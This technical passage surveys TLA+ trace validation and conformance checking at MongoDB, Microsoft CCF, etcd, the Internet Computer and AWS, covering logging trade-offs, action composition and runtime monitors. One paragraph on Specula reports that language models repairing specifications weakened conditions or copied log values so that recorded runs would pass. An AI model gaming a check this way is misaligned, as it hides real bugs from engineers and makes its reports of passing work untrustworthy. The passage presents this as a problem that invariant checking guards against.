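Leaving information out of a log saves programming effort but makes TLC search more. Cirstea and colleagues measured the extra search by counting the distinct states TLC explored when checking logs of correct runs. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for breadth-first search and the second is for depth-first search. A single number means both gave the same result, and a dash means TLC had not finished after an hour.

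| Resource managers | Log lines | Variables, actions and arguments | Variables only | Actions and arguments | Action names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 19 | 211 / 35 | 48 / 22 | 246 / 58 |
| 8 | 33 | 35 | 8,000 / 73 | 640 / 42 | 22,000 / 695 |
| 12 | 73 | 74 | – / 209 | 11,000 / 86 | 2.5 million / 27,000 |
| 16 | 90 | 91 | – / 270 | 205,000 / 107 | – / 557,000 |

Breadth-first search extends every partial match by one log line before extending any of them further. Depth-first search follows one match as far as possible and can stop as soon as it reaches the end of the log. According to TLA+'s *Trace Validation*, TLC gained a depth-first option in January 2024. This option helps mainly with logs that fit the specification, because to reject a log TLC has to rule out every path, whatever order it searches in.

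Incomplete logs can also be checked with little computation. With 12 resource managers, a log of all the variables but only the transaction manager's actions also required 74 states. In a second program, a distributed key-value store, the actions and their arguments determine all the variables. A 308-line log of only the actions and arguments required 310 states, while breadth-first search with only the variables logged ran out of time.

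Thin logs are also less reliable, because TLC may explain a faulty run with values that never occurred. For example, suppose the log of the counting program contains only the names of actions:

`RMPrepare`, `TMRcvPrepared`, `RMPrepare`, `TMRcvPrepared`, `TMCommit`

This could be a correct run in which rm-0 and rm-1 each prepared once. But the list of names would be the same if rm-1 crashed before it prepared, rm-0 sent its message twice, and the logging code wrongly recorded the resend as another `RMPrepare`. TLC would then assign the second pair of events to rm-1 and accept a run in which the transaction manager committed too early. If the log included the arguments, TLC would stop at the third line. A log with neither variables nor names records only how many steps the program took, and almost any specification can match that.

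A thin log can still reveal a fault. If the logging code doesn't record resends, the same crash leaves only one `RMPrepare` in the log, and no choice of arguments makes the commit legal. With 16 resource managers, Cirstea and colleagues detected the counting error in under a minute from the event names alone. A thin log is therefore a reasonable first test, provided nobody treats a pass as strong evidence.

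The number of states TLC explores roughly indicates how many ways the specification can explain the log. With 12 resource managers and full logging, TLC explored 74 states for 73 lines, the minimum possible, so only one behaviour fitted the log. If a breadth-first search explores millions of states for the same 73 lines, many behaviours match part of the log, and the explanation TLC accepts may be wrong.

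### When program and specification take different steps

Many mismatches arise because the program and the specification divide the same behavior into different atomic steps, and neither is at fault. A program step may leave the specification's variables unchanged, as when the program resends a message. The logging code must not record a resend as `RMPrepare`, which requires a resource manager that is still working. It can skip the entry or record the unchanged values without naming an action.

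The program may also need several steps for one step of the specification. Cirstea and colleagues ran into this in their program for detecting when a distributed computation has finished, in which the nodes pass a token around. The specification moves the token between nodes in one step, while the program sends a message that arrives later. They fixed this by logging when the token was sent but not when it was received. The program also sent the token as soon as a node finished its work, but the specification has a separate step for detecting that the node has finished, so they logged both steps.

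They found a real error only after removing these false alarms. Nodes kept passing the token after every node except the one that started it had finished. Thousands of logs from the corrected program have since passed the check.

Conversely, a program may do in one step what the specification does in two. In Raft, a server that receives new log entries from a leader with a higher term may update its own term and append the entries together, while the specification has a separate action for each. To match the two, the program can log two events in a row, or the trace specification can use action composition, written `A \cdot B`. This allows a step from state s to state t if A allows a step from s to some state u and B allows a step from u to t.

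Suppose a runtime checked against the approval specification executes a call as soon as the user approves it, and logs a single event in which the call leaves `pending` and both `grants[c]` and `runs[c]` go up by one. Neither `Approve(c)` nor `Run(c)` makes all three changes, so the log fails. Adding `Approve(c) \cdot Run(c)` to the trace specification lets the log pass.

Composition is a safe repair because it makes no new states reachable. If the composed step leads from s to t, the original specification already allowed t to be reached from s through u. Weakening an action's conditions can make new states reachable. For example, if someone made the log pass by letting `Run(c)` execute pending calls, the specification would also allow calls that nobody had approved.

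### Whether this would have helped MongoDB

Cirstea and colleagues say MongoDB had difficulties because its engineers did not let TLC infer the values they could not log and did not use composition to reconcile the steps. Mocket's developers reported two bugs in the published Raft specification, but Cirstea and colleagues consider these normal modelling patterns that composition can also handle.

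The diagnosis is only partly convincing. Inference would probably have saved MongoDB much of the work on locks and snapshots. But composition was not available in TLC in 2020, and it addresses the opposite of MongoDB's best-known mismatch, in which the specification changed leaders in one step and the servers took two. The engineers could have logged only one of the two steps, as Cirstea's team did with the token. The old leader steps down before the new one steps up, though, so there is briefly no leader. If the old leader had already begun to act as a follower in that interval, the log would probably still have failed the check, and somebody would have had to change the specification.

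MongoDB's engineers also knew in 2020 that they could log only some of the values, and they feared this would make the check "too permissive" and let bugs through (Davis, 2025, *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*). The list of five action names above shows that this can happen. The key-value store shows that the risk depends on what the log leaves out, since TLC can safely infer a missing value when the rest of the log determines it. A team can test its own logging by seeding a fault, such as the counter, and seeing whether the log still fails the check.

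A permissive specification causes the same trouble even when the log is complete. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write TLA+ specifications of existing code and repair them until the program's logs pass. The models tended to weaken conditions or copy values from the log into the specification instead of correcting it. For a Raft implementation in the database Kudu, the repaired specification let a server overwrite the end of its Raft log unconditionally. The recorded runs passed, but the specification now allowed a delayed message to delete committed data.

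Specula guards against this by also running TLC on every repaired specification to check whether it now allows forbidden states. This catches a bad repair only if it breaks one of the specification's invariants. In the Kudu case, TLC found that the rule that servers agree on committed entries was violated, and the correct repair overwrites entries only when they conflict. Cheng's team has found 249 bugs in 48 systems with this combination.

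Davis later worked with Hackett, Wrench and colleagues on a related tool, described in *OmniLink* (2026). They argue that a precise but wrong specification is more useful in practice than a permissive one, because a log will fail the check against it and somebody will investigate.

### Checking one step at a time on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer is a blockchain platform that runs smart contracts, programs that can hold and transfer digital assets. Its engineers had used TLA+ to look for reentrancy bugs, which arise when someone calls a contract again before it finishes an earlier call. Maric (2025), in *Yet more code conformance checking*, reports that one such bug, in a Bitcoin-backed token, could have been worth millions to an attacker. The team fixed the bug, verified the TLA+ specification, and reviewed the specification with the lead engineer.

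A couple of weeks later, someone adding a new feature accidentally reintroduced a variation of the bug. Maric had finished with the specification by then and did not notice. A manual security review caught the bug at the last minute. This is a clear example of spec drift, since the proof remained correct but did not cover the new code.

Maric then built a conformance check for the contracts that govern the platform, which make decisions such as whether to upgrade its software. Macros in the Rust code record the state before and after each step, but only in test builds. At the end of every test, a tool checks the recorded steps against the specification. Maric knew of MongoDB's discouraging experience but thought his team's situation was different, because it had written its specifications after the code and they matched it closely.

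The checking tool is Apalache, which translates TLA+ into formulas for an automatic solver. Specifications often allow an action to use any number up to some limit. TLC tries these numbers one by one, so a limit small enough for TLC may be far too small for real token amounts. Apalache's solver handles a large limit easily because the recorded states already determine the number.

For each recorded step from state s to state t, Maric creates a tiny specification that starts in s and can step only to t, and only if the original next-state relation allows it. Apalache then looks for a deadlock. If the tiny specification can't take a step, the recorded step was illegal. Maric thinks he chose this form to stop the check from accepting a step that changes nothing where the specification requires a change.

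With this method, a test can start from any prepared state, and Maric does not have to log what users and other contracts do between steps. He calls the approach "not really sound" and best effort.

Suppose the i-th of n recorded steps leads from state sᵢ to state tᵢ. The states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, tₙ form a behaviour of the specification if s₁ is a legal initial state, every step passes its check, and each step begins where the previous one ended (tᵢ = sᵢ₊₁). The log must also record every variable, because otherwise the solver can choose one value for a missing variable at the end of a step and a different value at the start of the next.

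The argument fails if the log omits a state change between recorded steps. Suppose a user approves call c once and the runtime executes it, so that `grants[c]` and `runs[c]` are both 1 and `approved` is empty. The runtime then restarts and restores an old copy of its approvals table without logging the change. The next recorded step begins with c in `approved` again and executes it a second time. Each execution is a legal `Run(c)` step, so both pass when steps are checked separately. The trace as a whole would fail, because no action returns c to `approved` without also adding a grant.

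Testing each recorded starting state against the inductive invariant works better than requiring every step to start where the last one ended, which would cause false alarms whenever a user did something legitimate in between. For approvals, the invariant is `runs[c] + u(c) <= grants[c]`. After the faulty restart, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so the test fails before the second execution. If every starting state satisfies the invariant and every step is legal, every recorded end state satisfies it too, whatever happened between steps.

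Maric's method is slow because it restarts Apalache for every pair of states, but it is just fast enough to run with the team's automatic tests. Checking a program while it runs would be even more useful. Davis, replying to Maric, mentions a plan to let TLC read a log during a test and stop the test soon after the first mismatch. Cirstea's team has suggested using trace validation as a runtime monitor that blocks unsafe steps. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) describes an existing monitor that compares the services of the network platform µONOS with TLA+ specifications in near real time.

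### Ordering events by cause

All the methods so far sort events into a single sequence before checking them. This can hide faults, because a process's action may look like a response to an earlier event when no message about that event had reached the process.

Hackett and Beschastnikh illustrate this with two processes, Alice and Bob, that keep copies of a number x and send each other updates. Alice raises x from 0 to 1, sends the new value to Bob, and raises x again to 2. Bob then raises x from 2 to 3, although he has no way of knowing that x is 2, and only afterwards receives Alice's message. The sorted log still looks correct if the specification treats x and the messages separately, because x goes up by one each time.

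Their tool, TraceLink, detects such cases with vector clocks. Every process keeps a count of its own events and the latest counts it has received from others, and attaches these to its messages. By comparing the counts, TraceLink determines whether one event could have influenced another. If neither event could have influenced the other, they may have happened in either order. This is true of Alice's second increase and Bob's, so Bob's may also come first, and in that order x cannot be 2 when he reads it.

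In *TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs*, Hackett and Beschastnikh (2025) applied the tool to programs built with PGo, a compiler that turns one design into both a TLA+ specification, which TLC can check, and a working Go program. Because PGo produces both, TraceLink can add the logging and write the trace specification automatically. Cirstea's team took two hours to do the same job by hand for a small lock service.

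Checking every possible order of events takes too long. On a key-value store with three servers, one such check had not finished after 12 hours. TraceLink therefore follows a single order, but at each state it also tests the next event of every other process that could have gone first. This "sidestep" made the reported counterexamples 29% shorter on average, which left fewer irrelevant events around the fault, but it caught few additional bugs. Depending on the set-up, TraceLink detected known bugs in 50% to 87% of attempts, so one passing log is weak evidence that the system matches its specification.

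The tool found nine bugs in components that PGo's users had to trust:

- Six were wrong assumptions in the designs. One assumed that messages sent over separate network connections arrive in the order of sending. Others assumed that timeouts always happen, or that servers detect each other's failures perfectly.
- Two were in TraceLink's own logging code, which produced inconsistent vector clocks.
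- One was in PGo. It swapped the arguments of an operator that merges two tables, where the order decides which entry wins if both tables have the same key.

All earlier tests had missed the compiler bug because the specification's author had made the same mistake, writing the arguments in the wrong order. The two errors cancelled out, so the compiled program behaved as the author intended, although the specification did not. Model checking also missed the error in the specification, because nobody had thought the intended behaviour needed to be stated as a property.

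These results are more modest than "nine bugs in verified systems" might suggest. TLC still found no violations after Hackett and Beschastnikh corrected the designs, so the wrong assumptions had not been hiding any failure of the stated properties. Nobody could have known that without repeating the check with realistic assumptions.

TraceLink needs a complete log from the start of the run, so it can't handle a log with missing events or one whose oldest entries the system has deleted to save space. That would be a serious restriction for an agent runtime that keeps sessions open for weeks. Maric's method has an advantage here because it can start from any recorded state.

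It also works only with PGo. OmniLink, by Hackett and colleagues, removes this restriction and checks hand-written programs that run several threads on one machine. The program logs when each call begins and ends, so nobody has to find the exact line at which a step takes effect. TLC then searches for an order of the calls that the specification allows. A call that ended before another began must come first, but overlapping calls can go in either order.

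OmniLink found two errors in the specification of WiredTiger, MongoDB's storage engine, both of which made it too strict. For example, the specification required transactions to commit in timestamp order, while WiredTiger allows other orders if the transactions change different keys. OmniLink also found a new bug in BAT, a research search tree that many threads can use at once. Its key lookup function sometimes read a version of the tree that was not yet supposed to be visible. BAT's authors confirmed the bug in their code, although the design had a formal proof of correctness.

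## Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework: checking on every code change

A conformance check protects against spec drift only if somebody keeps running it. Engineers at Microsoft built trace validation into the automated tests of the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a large program that changes every week.

CCF is open-source software for cloud applications that must stay trustworthy even if the cloud's operator is not. It runs applications inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operating system cannot read. It also keeps copies of an append-only ledger on several machines. Azure Confidential Ledger, a service for records that nobody should be able to alter, runs on CCF.

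*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the framework has 63,000 lines of C++. On average, developers merge 16 changes a week and release a minor version or patch every 11 days. At that pace, a specification last compared with the code a month ago is about 70 changes behind. Most of those changes probably don't touch the consensus code, which has only about 2,200 lines, but somebody would have to read them to be sure.

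### How the protocol differs from Raft

CCF's machines, or nodes, agree on the ledger through a consensus protocol derived from Raft. As in Raft, a leader sends new entries to its followers in append messages. A follower replies with an acknowledgement (AE-ACK) or a rejection (AE-NACK). Each election term should have at most one leader.

Four of CCF's changes matter for the bugs below:

- **Signatures.** An entry counts as committed only once the leader has also committed a later entry that contains its signature over the ledger so far.
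- **One-way messages.** Nothing links a reply to the message it answers. A leader that receives a rejection doesn't know which of its messages the follower rejected, and the rejection may be an old one that the network delayed.
- **Catching up.** If a follower's ledger differs from the leader's, its rejection includes an estimate of the last position where the two agree. The leader then resends entries from there.
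- **Changing members.** Operators can replace nodes while the service runs. During the change, the leader needs a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one. A removed node has to keep running until the ledger records its retirement.

Howard and colleagues describe the resulting algorithm as unproven, so earlier work on Raft's correctness did not establish whether CCF was correct.

### From specification to automatic check

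The project wrote CCF's code first and added a TLA+ model of its consensus protocol in July 2021. CCF's *TLA+ specifications* (2021) gives the model's first purpose as catching problematic edge cases in CCF's version of Raft. The current specification, adapted from a published specification of Raft, has 17 actions and 13 variables.

For the first two years, nobody systematically checked the specification against the code. Different people worked on each, and they understood the protocol differently. The team corrected safety violations that existed only in the specification, while the code contained bugs that model checking the specification could not find.

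Work on trace validation began in spring 2023. Unlike MongoDB's server, CCF already had a test driver that runs the consensus code of several nodes deterministically, one step at a time. The driver replaces unrelated parts of CCF with simple stand-ins and can delay, reorder or drop messages. Since only one node acts at a time, a single clock can order all the events.

The engineers added 15 log statements where a node sends a message, receives one or changes its role. The statements record small values such as the length of the ledger, but not its entries.

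The team then took the trace of a simple test in which nothing goes wrong and matched it to the specification line by line. Whenever a line didn't fit, they read the code and decided whether to correct the code or the specification. Some mismatches were harmless. For example, the specification kept messages in a set, so sending the same message twice changed nothing, while the trace showed two messages. The trace specification now counts copies. Lost messages leave no line in the trace, so the trace specification uses action composition to let any messages disappear before each step, and TLC searches for losses that fit the rest of the trace.

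A change to the CCF repository on 11 January 2024 extended the automatic check to every test scenario still in use. If a developer changes the consensus code in a way that the specification forbids, and one of the scenarios exercises the change, the check fails before more mismatches accumulate. Somebody then has to correct the code or the specification. The build configuration saves the trace files when a run fails, so the developer can see where the mismatch began.

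The automatic tests also check the specification itself. Exhaustive model checking takes too long unless the bounds are very tight, so the team mostly uses simulation, in which TLC follows random behaviours for a fixed time. The engineers made failures less likely in the simulation, because a network that constantly breaks down never reaches interesting states.

Once the traces matched, the team began designing new features in the specification first. One was a message that lets a retiring leader nominate its successor.

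### What the work cost

Improving the driver and adding the log statements took about a day. At MongoDB, recording consistent snapshots of a server took about a month. CCF's deterministic driver probably accounts for most of the difference.

Getting most of the consensus traces to pass took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. Writing the trace specification, about 400 lines, was a minor part of the work. The engineers spent more time extending TLC, finding out whether each mismatch came from the code or the specification, and working out how to model the differences. Later teams can reuse the TLC extensions, so they could need less time. However, the two engineer-months don't include writing the original specification or the two-day TLA+ workshops that Microsoft ran for the team.

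The consensus specification went through 107 changes during this work, even though it had already passed a good deal of model checking. This indicates how far a well-tested specification can be from the program it describes.

A second specification, which describes only what clients can observe, took much less effort. Its two variables are a history of requests and responses, and the versions of the ledger that successive leaders hold. Validating traces against it took one engineer-week, and CCF's own developers did almost all of the work. They did not have to change the C++ code, because a test client can record the traces through the service's public interface. A client observes only its own transactions, so the trace specification reconstructs the others from the transaction numbers.

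With breadth-first search, TLC needed about an hour to check one trace against this second specification, which could have made automatic checking impractical. Depth-first search reduced the time to less than a second.

### A rejection that advanced the commit point

Howard and colleagues report that the team fixed six serious bugs in the consensus protocol before they affected users. In the bug with AE-NACK messages, a small mismatch caused a serious fault.

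For each follower, the leader keeps a `matchIndex`, the last position up to which it knows the follower's ledger agrees with its own. The leader uses these values to decide what a majority holds and therefore what it can commit. In the specification, a rejection left `matchIndex` unchanged, but the traces showed that the program could lower it.

The team changed one line of the specification to match the code and ran the simulation again. TLC then found a behaviour of 34 states that violated one of the main safety properties. A lower number had looked harmless, because a leader that underestimates its followers should only commit later than necessary.

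An engineer translated this behaviour by hand into a 150-line test. The test confirmed that the real program could advance its commit point after receiving a rejection, even though a rejection doesn't show that any node has stored anything. The cause was a reused variable in an aggressive version of an optimization that the Raft paper suggests. The paper also implies that `matchIndex` never decreases except after an election. When the team added this as a property, TLC found a shorter counterexample, which helped them fix the bug.

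If the team had stopped when the trace passed, the specification would have contained the same bug as the code, and every later trace would have passed too. As with Specula's repairs, checking the safety properties again protected against this.

### A fault that the tests had already triggered

The early-truncation bug had been in the code for some time. The existing tests triggered it but still passed because their assertions were too weak to detect it.

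The bug came from the estimates that followers include in rejections. A leader cannot distinguish a current estimate from one sent in an earlier term, so it may resend entries that the follower already has. If the entries agree, the follower should keep its ledger, but CCF's followers treated the first append message of a new term as a sign of conflict and deleted everything after the message's starting position.

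Suppose nodes A and B hold entries 1 to 8, all committed, and node C holds only 1 to 5. A becomes leader in a new term and receives an old rejection from B with the estimate 5. A therefore sends B entries 6 and 7. B cuts its ledger back to entry 5 and adds the two entries, so only A still has entry 8. If A crashes, B can become leader with C's vote, and committed entry 8 is lost.

If A keeps running, its next message gives entry 8 back to B, so a test that compares the final ledgers finds nothing wrong. The trace still fails, because the specification has no step in which a follower deletes entries that agree with the leader's. The team's fix makes followers delete entries only when there is a real conflict.

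The engineers reproduced the bug with a scenario whose trace was 305 events long when the fault appeared. Few people would think of such a sequence when deciding where to put assertions.

Likewise, if a test of an agent runtime checks only at the end that an approved tool ran once, it would not detect a run before the approval.

### The other four bugs

- **Votes from the wrong majority.** While operators were changing the members, CCF counted votes against the old and new groups combined. If five new nodes replaced three old ones, the five could elect a leader without any of the old nodes. Two old nodes that had not heard of the change could elect another in the same term. TLC found this after 48 hours of exhaustive checking on a 128-core machine. Operators had always added or removed one node at a time, which kept the bug from causing harm.
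- **Entries from earlier terms.** Raft forbids a new leader to commit older entries until it can also commit one of its own, but CCF's code omitted this check. The team noticed while comparing the code with the specification. Their first fix passed every test and went into the codebase. Months later they made the specification more accurate for trace validation, and simulation showed that the fix was itself unsafe.
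- **Acknowledging too much.** A follower could acknowledge everything up to the end of its own ledger, including entries that conflicted with the leader's. The team found this while working on the early-truncation bug.
- **Retiring too early.** A removed node could stop responding before all future leaders were certain to know about its removal, which could leave the service permanently stuck. The test driver had only a crude imitation of membership changes, and the specification was simplified in the same way, so the two could agree while both differed from the real system. Simulation found the bug after the team had made both more realistic.

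The specification of what clients observe also exposed a gap in the documentation. An old leader that hasn't yet detected its replacement can answer a read without including the latest committed writes. TLC found an example in four seconds. The team decided to keep this behaviour, which is rare and acceptable for most applications, and to document it more clearly.

Trace validation directly led to only some of these discoveries. In a comment in TLA+'s documentation, Kuppe credits it with finding two significant data-loss issues using only about a dozen executions. It probably contributed more by making the specification accurate enough for the other checks to be informative. Model checking explored roughly 100 million states of the consensus specification, while the end-to-end tests reached about 10,000 states of the program.

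### What the checks leave out

The compiler removes the consensus logging from production builds, so the logging doesn't slow the service down, but it also doesn't record what the service does for real users. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking*, which describes a monitor for a running system, classifies CCF's trace validation as offline.

The check covers only what the scenarios exercise. The driver had 13 handwritten scenarios when the work began, and the team added more as it found bugs. An earlier attempt to generate scenarios at random failed because those scenarios rarely did anything interesting. The driver runs nodes one step at a time, so it cannot reveal faults that arise when threads interfere with each other. The traces omit the contents of ledger entries, so a follower that stored the wrong data at the right position might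 pass.

Howard and colleagues chose bounded model checking over a full proof to save developers' time, and suggested that AI might eventually make that trade-off unnecessary. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes two of CCF's safety properties among 70 for AI agents to prove. The best model proved 31 of the 70.

The code that the team checks can also differ from the program that customers use. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild such programs from their source code, reports that CCF dropped support for Intel's SGX processors in version 6.0.0, while Azure Confidential Ledger still ran the SGX-based CCF. Checks on the newest code therefore don't directly cover that service. When the researchers compiled version 5.0.6, the result did not match the official release until CCF's developers told them which directory path to use. Without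 a match, an outsider can't confirm that the running program comes from the source code that passed the checks. The documentation for newer versions explains enough to reproduce the build without help.

### Whether CCF still maintains its specifications

Both specifications appear to be in active use. In January 2026, Microsoft's *TLA+ Specifications* described them and gave commands for producing and validating a trace. These commands differ from those in Microsoft's documentation for version 5, so somebody has reworked the tools since then. People rarely do that for abandoned specifications, although the results of a recent run would be stronger evidence than documentation.

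### The same method in etcd's Raft library

etcd is a database that stores the configuration and state of Kubernetes clusters, and many other projects use its Raft library. joshuazh-x (2023), in *TLA+ spec and trace validation for raft consensus algorithm in etcd implementation*, proposed adding a specification and trace validation modelled on CCF's. Kuppe's slides connect the work to a plan at Azure to add a new feature to the library, a cluster of two nodes and a "witness", a third member that helps to decide elections.

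Some maintainers worried about maintaining two versions of the same algorithm. In the discussion of joshuazh-x's proposal, one reviewer replied that code and specification should rarely conflict, and that some resistance to risky changes was good. The reviewer also thought the specification would "not rot" if trace validation tied it to the code. The maintainers wanted the logging to add no overhead in production, so the compiler includes it only when a developer enables it.

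They merged the work on 18 April 2024. It had found no new bugs, which is not surprising because joshuazh-x had written the specification to match code that had worked well for years. The aim was to catch future mistakes. In *TLA+ Trace validation*, joshuazh-x demonstrated the specification by using it to reproduce a known fault that could make etcd lose data.

The review before the merge showed how easily such a check can mislead people. One reviewer ran the example trace and it failed. Another ran the model checker, which reported no errors but had explored only one state. The configuration file lacked the initial set of servers, so nothing could happen in the model. That reviewer noticed the number of states and asked about it.

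The maintainers left several problems for later. If a server crashes, its trace may survive even though some of its data never reached the disk, so a correct run can fail the check. They also postponed adding the check to etcd's automatic tests. One maintainer suggested keeping the specification in a separate repository with dedicated maintainers, but the group did not decide whether to do this.

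The original proposal was still open in March 2025, almost a year after the merge, and it is unclear whether anyone runs the check regularly. For their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues used a specification that Specula had generated from etcd's code, not the one in etcd's repository, possibly only because the same group built Specula. The generated specification also had an error. One of its properties compared a leader's term with the term in which an entry was created, instead of the term in which it was committed. An AI agent found a 47-step counterexample. Trace validation alone could not have caught this error, because it doesn't test the stated properties.

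etcd does have another kind of conformance check. Its robustness tests send requests to a cluster while causing failures, record the responses, and compare them with a model of how etcd should behave, as etcd's documentation explains. This resembles CCF's check of what clients observe. It can detect a lost write once a client reads the data, but it doesn't compare the steps inside the Raft library with a specification, so a fault there can go unnoticed until it changes a response.

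## Amazon: production logs, reference models and the Cedar policy engine

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have used TLA+ since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that they had applied it to ten large systems. In the database DynamoDB, TLC found a bug that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest example took 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. In another case, an engineer specified an algorithm with a known bug. TLC found the bug in seconds, then showed that the team's reviewed fix did not work.

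Engineers who heard that Amazon checked its designs formally usually asked how anyone knew that the code implemented them. Newcombe and colleagues wrote, "The answer is we do not know." They knew of no tool that could compare a specification with distributed systems as large as Amazon's. They still considered the work worthwhile, since code that faithfully implements a broken design is also broken, and a good invariant helps programmers decide which assertions to write.

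Amazon's teams have since closed part of this gap by checking service logs, keeping simple models next to the code, and running a verified model and a production program on the same inputs. They now use Cedar, a policy engine developed with the last method, to decide which tools AI agents may call.

### Checking service logs with PObserve

In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai report that many Amazon engineers struggled to learn TLA+, which resembles mathematics more than programming. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language for describing a design as state machines that send each other messages. Engineers on S3, Amazon's storage service, used P to check a redesign that made every read return the latest write.

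P left the same question open. Service teams kept pointing out that customers run the implementation, not the design. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks logs from tests or from production against P specifications after the events have happened. P's documentation describes the process:

- A parser, which the service team supplies, turns log lines into events with timestamps.
- A sequencer merges the events from all machines into one stream, sorted by time.
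- Each specification receives the events it needs and acts as a runtime monitor, a program that reports when a stated property fails.

PObserve reads the logs that a service already writes, so nobody has to add logging code, but a monitor can only check what those logs record. If an agent runtime logs the name of a tool but not its arguments, a monitor can't check whether the command that ran was the one somebody approved. The parser contains the state mapping, so a mistake there can hide a fault in the service.

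PObserve's specifications are global invariants, so it can miss faults that trace validation with TLC would catch, such as the transaction manager that counted repeated messages. But a monitor can use very little compute, because it doesn't have to search for a behaviour that matches the log. Brooker and Desai give no figures for the faults PObserve has found.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Checking a running program's events against a property is known as runtime verification. A monitor sees only what has happened so far, and a cloud service may run for years, so "true" and "false" are not enough. The usual approach adds a third verdict:

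- **False** means that no continuation of the run could satisfy the property.
- **True** means that every continuation would satisfy it.
- **Not yet known** means that some continuations would satisfy it and others would not.

The safety property "no call runs without approval" becomes permanently false at the first unapproved run. It never becomes true while the system keeps running, because the next event might violate it. The property "somebody approves call c" becomes true when the approval arrives, and until then a monitor can't rule out a later approval.

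A finite log can never refute a liveness property, because by the standard definition any finite run can still be extended to satisfy it. For example, if a request has waited a week, the property "every request eventually gets a decision" may still hold, because the decision may come tomorrow. A log can't confirm this property either, since a later request might go unanswered, so the monitor reports "not yet known" forever. TLC can refute such a property in a specification by finding a loop in the state graph in which the decision never comes. Amazon's engineers once missed a liveness bug in a lock manager because they had asked TLC to check only safety properties.

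In practice people replace the liveness property with a deadline, such as "every request gets a decision within ten minutes". This is a safety property, so a log can show that it was violated. But the monitor needs a timer, because a decision that never arrives produces no event.

### A monitor worked by hand

The approval property used throughout, `runs[c] <= grants[c]`, needs only a small monitor. For each call c, the monitor keeps a counter n that starts at 0. An approval of c adds one to n, and a run of c subtracts one. If n falls below 0, the verdict is false.

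Suppose a user approves a call and the runtime executes it, crashes, and executes it again after restarting:

| Time | Event | n | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | request c | 0 | not yet known |
| 10:00:04.1 | approve c | 1 | not yet known |
| 10:00:04.3 | run c | 0 | not yet known |
| 10:00:09.0 | run c | −1 | false |

The monitor catches the duplicate run regardless of how the runtime stores its approvals, and it needs only one number per call, even if the log has millions of lines. But it must receive every event in the right order.

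Suppose only the first three events happened, so the runtime behaved correctly, but the approval service's clock is 0.3 seconds fast. The service stamps the approval 10:00:04.4, which puts it after the run in the sorted log, and the monitor reports a violation that never occurred. A wrong clock can also hide a violation. If the runtime executes c at 10:00:04.0, just before the approval, but its own clock is 0.3 seconds fast, the log looks correct. Vector clocks can reveal such cases if the services attach them to their messages. A live monitor also has to wait for late events before it sorts them, and a longer wait delays its alarms.

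Lost events cause similar problems. A correct run fails the check if its approval event is lost, and the duplicate run passes if the 10:00:04.3 run is lost, because it then looks like the first one.

If the events carry sequence numbers, the monitor can at least count how many are missing. Suppose k events are missing so far. At most k of them were approvals of c, so a violation is certain only if n < −k. At most k were runs of c, so the monitor can rule out a violation at that point only if n ≥ k. When −k ≤ n < k, the monitor should report "not known", even for a safety property. In the example with one lost run, k is 1 and n ends at 0, so the monitor can't determine whether the second run was legitimate. Reporting "not known" is more useful than a false pass because somebody can then look for other evidence.

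### ShardStore: models in the same language as the code

The S3 team used a different method for ShardStore, the program that stores customers' data on individual disks. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports that ShardStore had over 40,000 lines of Rust and held hundreds of petabytes at the time. ShardStore's engineers changed it constantly and wanted checks that would remain useful after the formal methods experts had left.

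For each component, the team wrote a reference model, a much simpler program with the same interface. ShardStore's index tracks where data is with an elaborate tree on disk, while its model uses an ordinary hash table. The models total only 450 lines. A test generates a random sequence of operations, applies each one to both the model and the real component, and compares the results. Some operations, such as reclaiming disk space or restarting cleanly, do nothing in the model, so they must not change the stored data in the real component either.

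These tests avoid most of the trouble MongoDB had with its server. They compare results at the interface, so they don't need a snapshot of internal state. They also run on one thread with a simulated disk in memory, which makes failures easy to reproduce.

A crash can legitimately lose recent writes, so Bornholt and colleagues needed a weaker comparison for crashes. Every write in ShardStore returns an object that reports whether the data is safely on disk. After a simulated crash, the test checks that every write reported as safe is still readable, unless a later one replaced it. A program that never reported a write as safe would pass this test, so the team also required that all writes be reported as safe after a clean shutdown.

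Separate tests vary the order in which threads run. One tool tries every order for small pieces of critical code, and another samples orders at random for larger tests. The team did not test crashes during concurrent operations, because it had found no effective way to automate this.

The checks kept 16 issues out of production, of which five concerned ordinary operations, five crashes and six concurrency. One of the crash bugs could make ShardStore lose data. ShardStore marked each block of data with two fixed bytes and a random identifier at both ends. If a crash cut off the last bytes of an identifier, ShardStore would later write a new block in their place, beginning with the two fixed bytes. If the fixed bytes happened to match the lost ones, the old block looked intact again, and the program that reclaims space skipped the new block and lost it. A developer found this bug with the random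 tests before submitting the change for review.

Failing sequences can be long, but the testing tool shortens them automatically. For another bug, it reduced 61 operations with 9 crashes to 6 operations with one crash.

Two of the 16 issues were errors in the reference models. One model handled a crash incorrectly, and another reused identifiers that other code assumed were unique.

The tests also missed a bug they should have caught. An engineer had added a cache to a component, but the tests made the cache so large that they rarely reached the code that handles cache misses. A later change introduced a bug in that code, which a reviewer found by reading it. When the team reduced the cache size, the tests found the bug immediately. The model was still correct, but the tests had not kept up with changes to the program. The team now measures which code the tests reach.

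### Who kept the models up to date

Two formal methods experts worked full-time on ShardStore's models and tests for nine months, and a third joined them for three months. Since then, ShardStore's own engineers have made almost all updates to the models, although none had previous experience with formal methods. By the time of the paper, they had written 18% of the combined model and test code, and four of them had written new tests for concurrent code.

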